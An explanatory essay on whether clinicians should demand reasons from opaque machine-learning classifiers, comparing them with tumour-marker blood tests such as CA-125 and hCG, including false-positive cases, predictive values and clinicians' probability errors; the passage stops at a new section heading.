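# The black box problem in clinical decision support: should clinicians demand reasons for automated test interpretations?

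## Test results that come without reasons

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient when they are making a decision, such as a warning about a drug dose, a probability of sepsis or a reading of a scan. A growing share of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases instead of having people write them. Such software is often a black box, meaning that its users can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The black box problem is the dispute over how this affects clinicians who have to act on the answer. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) report in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that some experts would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions altogether. Others reply that medicine already relies on things its practitioners cannot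 explain. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) mention paracetamol, laboratory tests and magnetic resonance imaging, all of which doctors use without fully understanding how they work.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor has two new results for a 61-year-old woman who has felt bloated for two months. The first is a blood test showing a CA-125 level of 90 units per millilitre, flagged because the laboratory's upper limit is 35. CA-125 is a tumour marker, a substance in blood or tissue whose level is associated with the presence of a cancer, in this case ovarian cancer. The second result comes from a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to assign a new case to a category or to give the probability that it belongs there. The hospital's system ran the classifier on the woman's record, and the output was only "high risk".

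Neither result comes with a reason, yet many doctors would object only to the classifier's. In a survey of intensive-care staff cited by Abgrall and colleagues, 71% were unsure whether AI is reliable enough for decisions on their unit or thought it is not. Abgrall and colleagues suspect that black boxes are part of the cause, along with the usual wariness of anything new, but the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Whether the doctor is right to ask more of the classifier than of the blood test depends on what she wants from a reason and what she would do differently if she had one.

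### Four meanings of "reasons"

She may want to know the test mechanism, which is how the test works in general and why its result should vary with the disease. She can look this up for CA-125. An analyser mixes the blood with antibodies that stick to the CA-125 protein, measures a signal from them and converts it into a concentration. Ovarian tumours often shed the protein, so its level tends to rise. For the classifier, she can perhaps get an outline of the computation from the supplier. It is harder to find out why the output should vary with the disease, and sometimes the only answer available is that it did so in the past cases.

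She may want a case explanation, an account of why the system gave this output for this patient. Most of the literature on black boxes is about this kind of explanation. Hatherley and colleagues use Joseph Wadden's definition, in which the problem arises when the patient and those caring for her cannot understand why an AI system arrived at its decision. But the blood test has no case explanation either. CA-125 also rises in endometriosis and several other benign conditions, and the laboratory can rerun the sample and confirm the result of 90 without knowing which tissue produced it.

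Accuracy evidence, by contrast, consists of studies showing how often outputs of this kind are right, and in which patients. The doctor also needs grounds for action, which are whatever makes it right to treat, investigate or wait, given the result and the rest of the case. These include her patient's symptoms and wishes and the risks of surgery, none of which a test result contains.

| What the doctor may want | With the CA-125 result | With the classifier's "high risk" |
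|---|---|---|
| Test mechanism | In textbooks | An outline of the computation; often no account of the link with the disease |
| Case explanation | None | None, unless a second program supplies one |
| Accuracy evidence | Many published studies | Differs greatly from product to product |
| Grounds for action | Partly in guidelines, partly in the rest of the case | Partly in guidelines, partly in the rest of the case |

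A case explanation does not in itself give grounds for action, though people easily assume it does. Hatherley and colleagues report the critics' point that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the user should accept it as true. Suppose a perfectly correct case explanation of "high risk" were that the woman's referral came from a cancer clinic. The doctor would then know exactly why the classifier gave that output, and would have good reason to discount it. Conversely, Hatherley and colleagues hold that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding an output in some situations, even when they cannot tell how the system works.

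### What a classifier is and how it learns

A classifier starts as a formula whose parameters have not been set. Its inputs, such as age, haemoglobin or the brightness of a pixel, are called features, and its parameters are numbers that set how much each feature counts. Ordish and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, also distinguish the algorithm from the model, two terms that people often confuse. The algorithm is the training procedure, and the model, which the hospital installs, is what that procedure produces when applied to data.

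One of the simplest formulas adds up the features, each multiplied by its own weight, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … , and then *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here the *x*s are the features, the *w*s their weights, and *b* a constant that sets the starting level. To set the weights, developers start from arbitrary values and run the formula on past cases with known outcomes. Suppose one case is a woman who had cancer (outcome *y* = 1), and the formula gives her *p* = 0.2. The error, *y* − *p*, is 0.8. A common rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, multiplied by the feature. If the fraction is 0.1 and the feature is "mass on ultrasound", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the weight for a mass goes up by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08. If the woman had the same mass and the same *p* but no cancer, the weight would go down by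 0.02. The developers repeat this over thousands of cases until the error stops shrinking. Then they fix the weights and test the model on cases they held back.

Nothing in the procedure refers to biology. A feature's weight grows because the feature was associated with cancer in the training cases, whether it is a sign of the disease or of the clinic to which doctors send women they are already worried about. The formula yields a probability, *p*, and the screen shows "high risk" when *p* is above a cut-off that a person chose, which might be 0.6 or 0.03.

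When a formula has only two or three features, anyone can check its output by hand. A deep neural network stacks many such formulas in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the features of the next. Hatherley and colleagues note that diagnostic models of this kind often contain millions of parameters. A doctor who examined these parameters would learn nothing about why her patient is at high risk.

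### Where the opacity comes from

A model can be opaque, or a black box, for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Ordish and Hall use a typology that Jenna Burrell published in 2016, which distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, where the supplier keeps the model as a trade secret, even though it may be simple enough for anyone to follow. The second is the user's lack of expertise, where a ward doctor cannot follow a model that a statistician can follow from the same documents. The third is the complexity of the model itself, which nobody can follow even with full access. A contract or a regulator can end secrecy, and a course or a helpful colleague can make up for missing expertise, but these remedies do little about complexity.

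The CA-125 assay is opaque to most doctors who order it because they lack the expertise to understand it, and perhaps a little because manufacturers keep some details of their reagents secret. Some chemists could go through the assay step by step, but no one can do that for a large neural network, so the classifier is more opaque than the blood test in this respect.

Hatherley and colleagues further divide the opacity of complex models into training opacity and inference opacity, a distinction they take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts who inspect a model cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from the training data. It arises because the parameters are so sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the cases. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why, in general, the model gives a certain output for a certain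 input. Hatherley and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, since it has more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory. A decision tree with four yes-or-no questions is easy to trace, but one with a million is not, even if each question is just as simple.

Inference opacity prevents the doctor from getting a case explanation. Training opacity matters more to whoever maintains the software. If the supplier retrains the model on new cases, nobody can work out from the data alone how the new version will behave, and evidence of the old version's accuracy cannot be assumed to apply to the new one.

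Some participants in the discussions that Ordish and Hall held objected to the term "black box", arguing that every model is interpretable in principle, given enough expertise and information. That is true in the sense that a computer can print every multiplication it performs, but the printout would be little help to a clinician with ten minutes per patient. The definition above still holds, because it depends on what the user can follow.

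Talk of "opening the box" tends to miss what the legal scholar Nicholson Price, cited by Ordish and Hall, calls practical black boxes. Unlike literal black boxes, in which the relationships are hidden from everyone, these are cases where an algorithm can find and state a relationship but the underlying biology is too complex for science to understand or for trials to test. A case explanation may then be available while the test mechanism is still missing. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product from Edwards Lifesciences, comes close to this. It forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave, using variables that its makers selected from millions of candidates, and Abgrall and colleagues write that its output has no straightforward physiological explanation. Software could show the anaesthetist which parts of the wave raised the index today, but she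 might still not know why such a wave should come before a fall in pressure.

### How often a positive result is right

Researchers can measure a test's accuracy without any of this. They run the test on people whose true condition they can establish by other means, then count how often the results are right and wrong. These counts yield a few measures, which can all be defined with one invented example.

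Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a cancer that 1% of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that 80% of people with the cancer test positive, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that 95% of people without it test negative. So 80 of the 100 people with the cancer test positive, and so do 495 (5%) of the 9,900 people without it.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 495 | 575 |
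| Negative result | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right, is 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Many people expect a far higher figure from a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It is low because the healthy outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces many false positives. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, is 9,405 out of 9,425, or 99.8%.

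There is a quicker way to the same answer, and it works for one patient at a time. The likelihood ratio says how many times more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive result it is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

0.80 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

A starting probability of 1% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 16 gives 16 to 99, which is a probability of 16 / (16 + 99), again about 14%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, and lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

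What makes the likelihood ratio useful is that the doctor can put in her own starting point. In a specialist clinic where 20% of the patients have the cancer, the odds before the test are 1 to 4. After a positive result they are 16 to 4, a probability of 80%. The test is the same and so is its output, yet its meaning has gone from "probably not" to "probably". The woman with the bloating lies somewhere between the two settings, since she has symptoms, and a doctor who wants to read either of her results has to form some view of where. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity hold steady from one setting to the other. They may not, for instance if tumours in the clinic are larger and easier to detect.)

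Calibration matters because a classifier's probability usually depends on how common the disease was in its training data. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the patients to whom it gives 20%, about 20% should have the disease. A classifier trained in the specialist clinic might give 80% to patients with a certain pattern of findings. If it is then used in the screening population, only about 14% of people with that pattern have cancer. It still separates the sick from the healthy as well as before, but its stated probability is nearly six times too high.

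The doctor has two positive results, but she can multiply the odds by both likelihood ratios only if the results are independent, meaning that among women with the cancer, and likewise among women without it, one result is no guide to the other. If both tests have a likelihood ratio of 16 and the starting odds are 1 to 99, multiplying twice gives odds of 256 to 99, or a probability of 72%. If CA-125 is one of the classifier's features, the results are not independent, and this calculation counts the same blood sample twice. To avoid the error, she needs to know what goes into the classifier, which is part of the test mechanism, but she does not need a case explanation.

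### From programs that gave reasons to programs that do not

The demand that medical software justify itself is older than machine learning in hospitals. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The best-known medical one, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford to give advice on antibiotics for serious infections, though it never went into routine use. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had used. The reasoning was that doctors can ask a human expert whether they considered some factor, so they should be able to ask a consulting program the same question.

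Computer programs that measure an electrocardiogram and print a diagnosis date from around 1960, and manufacturers later built them into the recording machines. The diagnosis, such as "atrial fibrillation", comes without reasons, and doctors got used to this. They can read the tracing themselves, since it is on the same sheet, although experiments have since tested how much a wrong diagnosis misleads them. In the 2010s, deep learning brought networks that work on the raw pixels of an X-ray or a photograph of the retina. These networks contain no rules to display, and doctors often have no quick way to redo the reading.

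Such products now reach hospitals in large numbers. Most figures come from the *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, a public register that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updates periodically. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology and none used generative AI. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026), a company's summary of its founder's study, gives an average of 1.8 authorizations a year up to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. Only nine of the 1,430 records in that study had gone through the FDA's pathology panel. The list is incomplete and leaves out software that falls outside device regulation, so the number of classifiers in use is higher.

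Being on the list is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may sound. According to Mesko, 1,553 of the devices came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and needs no new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for the devices cleared by early December 2025. He linked 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and 3 to a study of outcomes that patients would notice, such as death or readmission. The search would miss accuracy studies that manufacturers filed with the FDA but never published, so the other devices may have been tested too, but doctors cannot read those unpublished studies.

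ECRI (2026), a nonprofit organisation that tests medical equipment, reports that hospitals also have no consistent way of knowing whether the AI tools they have installed work as intended. It has a contract from the FDA to collect and publish twelve months of data on how AI devices perform in American hospitals.

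## Checking what stands behind a tumour-marker result

The woman's CA-125 result of 90 takes up one line of the laboratory report. To find out what that result is based on, her doctor would have to trace what happened to the blood sample after it left the clinic.

### From a tube of blood to a number

Laboratories measure CA-125 with an immunoassay, a test that uses antibodies to pick out one substance among the thousands in blood. Most tumour-marker assays catch the substance between two antibodies, so chemists call them sandwich assays. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces an FDA filing for a typical one, the Elecsys CA 125 II. The analyser goes through five steps:

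1. It mixes the woman's serum, the liquid part of her clotted blood, with two antibodies that bind to CA-125. One carries biotin, a vitamin that serves here as a hook. The other carries a ruthenium compound, which gives off light under a voltage.
2. Wherever there is a CA-125 molecule, both antibodies attach to it and form a sandwich.
3. The analyser adds tiny beads coated with streptavidin, a protein that grips biotin. It holds the beads in place and washes away everything else, including light-emitting antibodies that have not bound any CA-125.
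4. It applies a voltage and measures the light. The more CA-125 there was in the serum, the more sandwiches there are on the beads and the brighter the light.
5. It converts the light into a concentration by means of a calibration curve.

The curve is necessary because the analyser measures only light. The manufacturer supplies a master curve, and each laboratory adjusts it to its own instrument by running two calibrators, which are samples with a known amount of CA-125. Suppose 50 units correspond to 10,000 counts of light on the adjusted curve and 100 units to 19,000, and the curve is nearly straight between those points. The woman's sample gives 17,200 counts. That is 7,200 / 9,000, or 80%, of the way from the lower point to the upper one, so the analyser reports 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90 units.

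The doctor sees neither the light signal nor the curve, and often she cannot tell which manufacturer's antibodies the laboratory used. Experience with another marker, human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), suggests that the choice of antibodies can matter a great deal. Pregnancy tests detect this hormone, but some tumours make it too, in particular choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer of placental tissue. It circulates in several variants, and different manufacturers' antibodies bind different ones. Cole (2009), in *New discoveries on the biology and detection of human chorionic gonadotropin*, compared five automated assays on serum from 30 patients with tumours or related disorders. One woman with ovarian cancer had an hCG of 1 unit per litre on one assay and 115 on another. Cole complains that laboratories do not tell physicians which assay they use or what its limitations are.

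### The checks that replace a reason

Laboratory medicine relies on a series of checks, and people the doctor never meets carry out most of them.

Analytical validation shows that an assay measures the right substance, and precisely enough for its purpose. Staff measure one sample many times to see how far the results scatter, dilute samples to check that the result falls in proportion, and add substances that might interfere. The precision needed depends on the decision. *Trusting numbers* (White, 2002) gives the example of haemoglobin A1c, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over recent weeks. American guidelines at the time set a goal of less than 7% and called for more treatment above 8%. To tell those values apart in one patient, an assay needs an imprecision (the scatter of repeated measurements relative to their average) of less than 3%. Only about a quarter of nearly 200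 Australian laboratories could then achieve that, although they had to meet strict standards to keep their accreditation.

Validation applies to one version of an assay. Beckman Coulter submitted its Access OV Monitor test for ovarian cancer to the FDA again because it had changed the sample volume and one of the chemicals, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

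Once an assay is in use, the laboratory runs control samples alongside patients' samples every day, a practice called internal quality control. Suppose the CA-125 control has averaged 40 units over several months, with a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 47 is more than three standard deviations above that average, which would very rarely happen by chance, so staff hold back the patients' results until they find the fault. Internal quality control can miss an error that has been present from the start, because the laboratory's average would already include it. External proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results, can catch such errors.

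The upper limit next to the result comes from a reference range, which describes the results of people presumed to be healthy. Laboratories often take the middle 95% of those results, which puts one healthy person in twenty outside the range. The range can mislead when the patient differs from the people whose results were used to set it. For hCG the usual upper limit is 5 units per litre, but the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, also makes a little hCG, and blood levels rise around the menopause. Cole describes 43 postmenopausal women with levels of 8 to 28 from this harmless source. He also describes twelve patients who had waited years for a kidney transplant, which the hospital cancelled because a pregnancy test before surgery was positive. In each case it took months to identify the pituitary as the cause.

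These checks all concern whether 90 is the right number. Clinical validity is how well the number separates people with the disease from those without it in a stated group of patients. Clinical utility is whether patients who have the test end up better off than those who do not. A test can have validity without utility. In UKCTOCS, a British trial in about 200,000 women, yearly screening based on CA-125 found more ovarian cancers at an early stage but did not reduce deaths from the disease.

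Doctors do not always wait for evidence of validity either. Funston, Hamilton and colleagues (2020), in *The diagnostic performance of CA125*, set out to measure the test's accuracy in British general practice because it was widely used there and nobody knew how well it performed. The Elecsys filing lists only two clinical uses, detecting a recurrence of ovarian cancer and monitoring patients already diagnosed with it. A doctor who orders the test for bloating is using it for neither purpose, so she needs evidence from women with symptoms like her patient's.

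### How three tumour markers work, and how well

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is an enzyme that the prostate makes to keep semen liquid. Most of it goes into the gland's ducts and very little into the blood. Cancer disrupts the tissue and lets more PSA leak into the blood, but so does inflammation, and a benignly enlarged prostate makes more PSA. PSA is therefore fairly specific to the prostate, but not to cancer.

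The accuracy of a PSA test depends heavily on what counts as disease. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* cites an American Cancer Society analysis that pooled published studies of PSA. At the traditional cut-off of 4.0 nanograms per millilitre, sensitivity for any prostate cancer was 21% and specificity 91%, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. But "any prostate cancer" includes many tumours that would never have caused trouble. Autopsies of men who died of other causes have found prostate cancer in 30% to 45% of those in their fifties and in 80% of those in their seventies. A test that misses most of these tumours may still find many of the dangerous ones. We can also learn little from these figures about men who have symptoms. Merriel, Pocock and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy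 of prostate-specific antigen (PSA)*, point out that most attention has gone to screening men without symptoms.

CA-125 is part of MUC16, a large protein on the cells that line the abdomen, the chest and the womb. In 1981 researchers described an antibody that stuck to ovarian cancer cells, and they named its unknown target CA-125. They identified the protein only twenty years later, when doctors all over the world were already using the marker. The protein's location explains why the test gives so many false alarms, since anything that irritates those linings can raise the level. *Molecular Biomarkers for the Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer* lists pregnancy, menstruation, endometriosis, pelvic inflammation, fibroids and several other cancers as causes of a raised level. It puts sensitivity for early-stage ovarian cancer at 50% to 62% and specificity at 73% to 77%. In a study by the same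 team of 414 Asian women with a mass near the womb or ovaries, 31.5% of those with benign disease had a raised level.

With these figures, a positive CA-125 has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 to 2.7 for early-stage cancer. If the doctor thinks her patient has a 3% chance of such a cancer before the test, the result raises it to between 5% and 8%. This calculation treats every result over 35 alike, although a level of 90 is stronger evidence than one of 36, and it leaves out advanced cancers, which raise CA-125 more often. Age also matters. *CA125 and age-based models for ovarian cancer detection in primary care* tested an alternative to the fixed limit that calculates a woman's risk from her age and CA-125 level. In one version, women with a risk of 1% to 2.9% have an ultrasound scan, and those with a risk of 3% or more get an urgent cancer referral.

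CA 19-9, which doctors use mainly in pancreatic cancer, is a sugar structure that cells attach to proteins and fats. How it gets into the blood is less certain. *Complementary Use of Carbohydrate Antigens Lewis a, Lewis b, and Sialyl-Lewis a* proposes that healthy pancreatic ducts already secrete it in some people, and that a tumour blocks or disorganises the ducts so that it passes into the blood instead. If so, the marker has no special connection with cancer. That would fit the many benign causes of a raised level. *Current Approaches of Pancreatic Cancer Surveillance in High-Risk Individuals* lists pancreatitis, diabetes and liver disease among them, but adds that a level above 500 units per millilitre typically comes from a tumour.

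The right cut-off for CA 19-9 depends on the clinical question. Laboratories commonly use 37 units. *Laboratory diagnostics and follow-up of medullary thyroid cancer* cites a cut-off of 18.3 for recognising advanced medullary thyroid cancer after surgery, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 91%. Those percentages would not help someone investigating a patient for pancreatic cancer.

### When the mechanism is a reason to distrust the number

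A person needs a working copy of the gene for the enzyme FUT3 to make CA 19-9. The same enzyme produces the Lewis blood groups, so people without a working copy are called Lewis-negative. *Distribution of Lewis and Secretor polymorphisms and corresponding CA19‐9 antigen expression* reports that 9.8% of participants in a Chinese study population were Lewis-negative, and their CA 19-9 was undetectable. The article on medullary thyroid cancer gives about 6% for Caucasians and 22% for other populations. A doctor who knows this will not be reassured by a CA 19-9 near zero, because the patient may be unable to make the substance even with a large tumour. However, a few Lewis-negative patients with advanced pancreatic cancer have had measurable levels.

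A second enzyme, FUT2, competes with FUT3 for the same raw material. *CA19-9 as a Dynamic Biomarker for Continuous Monitoring of Therapeutic Efficacy* explains that in people without working FUT2, all the material goes to FUT3 and the normal level of CA 19-9 is higher. *The Interplay Between CA19‐9 and the Lewis Blood Group System* describes a cohort of 433 patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a chronic disease of the bile ducts. Among those without cancer, the median CA 19-9 level was 2 units in patients without FUT3, 17 in patients with both enzymes and 37 in patients with FUT3 alone. With a cut-off of 37, about half of that last group would have tested at or above the limit despite not having cancer. A genetic test could in principle give each patient a suitable range, but it still needs extensive validation, and doctors rarely know which enzymes a patient has.

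A PSA result is easier for her to check, because the facts she needs are in the notes. Finasteride, a drug for benign prostate enlargement, roughly halves PSA within about a year. Doctors therefore double the reading, so a result of 3, which looks normal, counts as 6. Prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate, can raise PSA well above the cut-off. The rise varies too much for a fixed correction, so doctors usually treat the prostatitis and repeat the test some weeks later. Knowing how finasteride works gave researchers a reason to look for an effect on PSA, but they had to measure PSA in men taking the drug to learn how large the effect was.

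Other failures come from the assay's design. Racek, Potočová and colleagues (2023), in *False positive result of human chorionic gonadotropin caused by human anti-mouse antibodies*, mention that biotin, taken as a supplement, can cause errors in assays that use biotin and streptavidin. In these assays, which include the Elecsys CA-125, free biotin can fill up the beads, so that the sandwiches wash away and the result is too low. Very large amounts of the target substance can also produce a low result. Cole explains that when hCG exceeds about 500,000 units per litre, it occupies both sets of antibodies separately and few sandwiches form. The reported level may then be below 100. If a scan suggests a tumour of placental tissue and the hCG is low, the laboratory should dilute the serum a thousandfold and measure again.

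### Forty false positives in one patient

Jennifer Rufer was 22 when she went to her doctor with irregular bleeding. White describes what followed without naming her. Her hCG was between 250 and 350 units per litre, but ultrasound examinations showed no fetus. An oncologist then looked for a tumour of placental tissue, but scans did not show one. Because the hCG stayed high, her doctors concluded that the tumour was hidden and started chemotherapy. After many months the level was still in that range. Surgeons removed her womb, in which pathologists found nothing remarkable. The level fell and then rose again. When a lung scan showed two suspicious spots, surgeons removed part of her right lung, which was also unremarkable. She had never had cancer, and more than 40 positive hCG results had been false. The Supreme Court of Washington's *Rufer v. Abbott Laboratories* (2005) records that none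 of the treatment was medically warranted and that she successfully sued both the hospital and Abbott, which made the test.

The cause was antibodies in her blood. Many people, possibly up to 40% according to White, have heterophilic antibodies, which bind to animal antibodies, and these assays usually use antibodies from mice. An antibody has two arms. If one binds to the assay's capture antibody and the other to its light-emitting antibody, they form a sandwich with no hCG in it, and the analyser counts the light as if hCG were present. Manufacturers add extra animal antibodies to their kits to bind the heterophilic ones. Cole found that Abbott's AxSym test, then the most widely used hCG test in the United States, had these extra antibodies in its diluting fluid but not in its antibody reagents, so undiluted serum was tested without them.

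Forty positive results would be overwhelming evidence only if each were independent of the others. Rufer's antibodies were in every sample, so repeating the same kind of assay repeated the error. Quality control did not reveal the error, because control samples do not contain the patient's antibodies. White writes that even the most rigorous quality assurance misses this kind of interference, and that it may affect 0.5% or more of all immunoassay results. Researchers have found it in CA-125 tests, among others.

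Other women besides Rufer were treated because of false-positive hCG results. Gershenson's *The Phantom hCG Phenomenon* recounts three cases that Cole published in 1998. Two of the women had chemotherapy, and one of those two also had a hysterectomy. The third had an exploratory operation for a suspected ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb). In 2000, Rotmensch and Cole reported in the *Lancet* on 12 women diagnosed with choriocarcinoma, all of whom had false-positive results. Gershenson notes that surgery left five of the 12 unable to have children and that six had needless chemotherapy.

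Larger counts come from the USA hCG Reference Service, a laboratory that doctors consulted about puzzling results. Cole and Khanlian (2004) reported 61 false positives among 189 women with persistently low levels of hCG and no evidence of pregnancy or tumour. Of these 61 women, 48 had already been treated for cancer they did not have. *A phantom human chorionic gonadotropin in the case of molar pregnancy* cites a count of 62 women treated needlessly out of 83, which may well include some of the same patients. Cole estimates that doctors wrongly assumed cancer in hundreds of women between 1999 and 2002. The true total is uncertain, and the proportion treated is probably lower among false positives in general, since doctors were more likely to consult the service about a patient who was not responding to treatment.

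Simple checks exposed the error. Racek and colleagues recommend four, in this order:

1. Measure hCG in the urine. Heterophilic antibodies are too large to pass into it, so the result should be negative if they are the cause.
2. Measure the blood again with another manufacturer's assay, preferably one without mouse antibodies.
3. Dilute the serum step by step. Real hCG falls in proportion, whereas a false signal usually does not.
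4. Treat the serum with a blocking agent that inactivates heterophilic antibodies, and repeat the test.

Rotmensch and Cole's 12 patients all tested positive for hCG in their blood and negative in their urine, and their results varied widely from one assay to another. Cole notes that the urine tests sold in America detect hCG only at 20 units per litre or more, and that urine can contain as little as a tenth of the level in blood, so a negative urine result may mean nothing unless the blood level is above 150 units per litre, as Rufer's was.

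Mistakes of this kind still happen. Racek and colleagues describe a 45-year-old Czech woman with a missed period and an hCG of about 1,450. Doctors looking for a pregnancy scraped out her womb twice and examined her abdomen through a laparoscope. A university hospital was considering methotrexate, a drug that ends ectopic pregnancies, when it repeated the test on its own analyser and found less than 1 unit. On three manufacturers' assays, the same sample gave 2,265, 4.2 and less than 1. After treatment with a blocking agent, the highest result fell from 2,265 to less than 1.2. Nobody had tested her urine. Nine years earlier, doctors had X-rayed her coronary arteries because of a raised troponin, a marker of heart damage, and found no sign of a heart attack. The troponin assay also used mouse antibodies, and Racek and colleagues suspect that its result was falsely high for the same reason.

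### How closely to question a trusted test

Rufer's doctors had reason to question the hCG test, but White quotes their hospital's head of obstetrics and gynaecology as saying that with a familiar test, "you just don't question the test". Racek and colleagues point out that hCG doubles about every 48 hours in a normal pregnancy, rises more slowly in an ectopic one, rises with a tumour and falls after a fetus dies. Rufer's level stayed the same for months, during aggressive chemotherapy, with no tumour on the scans. A doctor who knew nothing about antibodies could have noticed that this pattern fitted none of the possible diagnoses.

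The parties to the lawsuit disagreed about who should have known about the problem with the test. In *the rufer verdict* (2001), the University of Washington hospital blamed Abbott for neither fixing the test nor effectively warning about it. According to White, Rufer's lawyers argued that her doctors had missed twenty years of articles on the problem and ignored the manufacturer's warnings, and that the laboratory had failed to pass on the test's limitations. Cole adds that hCG tests had FDA approval only for detecting pregnancy. The notice about this was in the reagent box, which goes to the laboratory, so the doctors who used the test to look for cancer did not see it.

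White thinks it is unreasonable to expect doctors to keep up with the limitations of every test they order, and that laboratories would do harm by flooding them with warnings. He wants better use of the existing note on the request form and comment on the report. If the doctor writes down why she is ordering the test, the laboratory can check whether the result makes sense for that patient. The supplier could do more than the doctor or the laboratory, because correcting the assay protects every patient. Abbott quickly fixed its test once the lawsuits began, and Cole writes that his service then saw only five or six false positives a year, from a wide variety of assays.

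The cases also give some support to people who want case explanations. Evidence that the assay was accurate in general could not have helped Rufer, for whom it was wrong every time. She needed an account of why her own result was positive, and Rotmensch and Cole's patients eventually got one. But chemists worked it out through experiments on the women's blood, not from the assay's output. The first recommended check doesn't require an explanation either. If a urine test is negative, clinicians can tell that something is wrong with a blood result of 300 before anyone knows what.

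### What clinicians make of a positive result

Even a correct result is of little use to a doctor who misjudges what it means. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American primary-care practitioners four short cases and asked how likely the disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians derived the correct probability ranges from published research.

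| Disease and test | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: median estimate | After a positive result: evidence | After a positive result: median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

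Morgan and colleagues also calculated how much weight the practitioners gave to each positive result. Someone who goes from 80% to 95% after a chest X-ray has moved from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4.75, but the evidence supports only 2.6. The median ratio for the urine culture was 9, which was exactly right. For the exercise test it was 21, but it should have been between 2.0 and 2.7.

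Most of the overestimation comes from the starting probability. For the mammogram, the practitioners' median likelihood ratio was 44, somewhat above the correct range of 13 to 33. If they had applied that ratio to a starting probability of 0.25%, they would have reached 10%, close to the right answer. If they had used a correct ratio of 20 but still started from 5%, they would have reached 51%. So a doctor who fully understood how a mammogram works and knew its exact accuracy could still be wrong by a factor of ten if she didn't know how rare breast cancer is among 45-year-old women without symptoms.

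One question in the survey could be answered without clinical judgement because it supplied all the numbers: a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer for the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. More than half of the participants were still in training, but the experienced physicians did about as badly. These errors would also affect treatment. In the urinary case, 71% said they would give antibiotics after a positive culture to a man who had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating.

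*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same pattern in Turkey, based on interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul in 2021 and 2022. Their estimates were too high in all six cases, which included COVID-19 and screening for cervical and colorectal cancer. On a similar question that supplied the numbers, their answer was again 95%.

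Clinicians are familiar with the X-rays and urine cultures they order, and a doctor can look at an X-ray herself, yet the practitioners still overestimated the probability of disease. Printing that probability for patients of the same age with the same symptoms might help more than any explanation of how the test works, provided that someone has measured it in such patients.

### What the doctor has in place of a case explanation

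The laboratory can give the doctor a quantity that exists independently of the assay. CA-125 is a substance in the woman's blood, so another laboratory can measure it with different antibodies. If the second result is 4, the first was probably an artefact. If it is 80, interference is much less likely, although the cause could still be benign.

She can also compare the woman with herself. A second sample some weeks later, on the same assay, shows whether the level is rising, and this comparison does not depend on how well the reference range suits her. A steady rise is more worrying than a level that stays put. (A steady level may also be a sign of interfering antibodies, as it was with Rufer.)

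The doctor can telephone laboratory staff who know how the assay fails. She might mention the patient's bloating and the biotin supplement she takes for her hair. The staff can tell her whether biotin affects their kit and whether it is worth sending the sample elsewhere, but not whether the patient has cancer. For that, the doctor needs a different kind of evidence. An ultrasound scan of the ovaries, which does not use antibodies, would tell her more than many more CA-125 tests.

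## Putting the same checks to a machine-learning classifier

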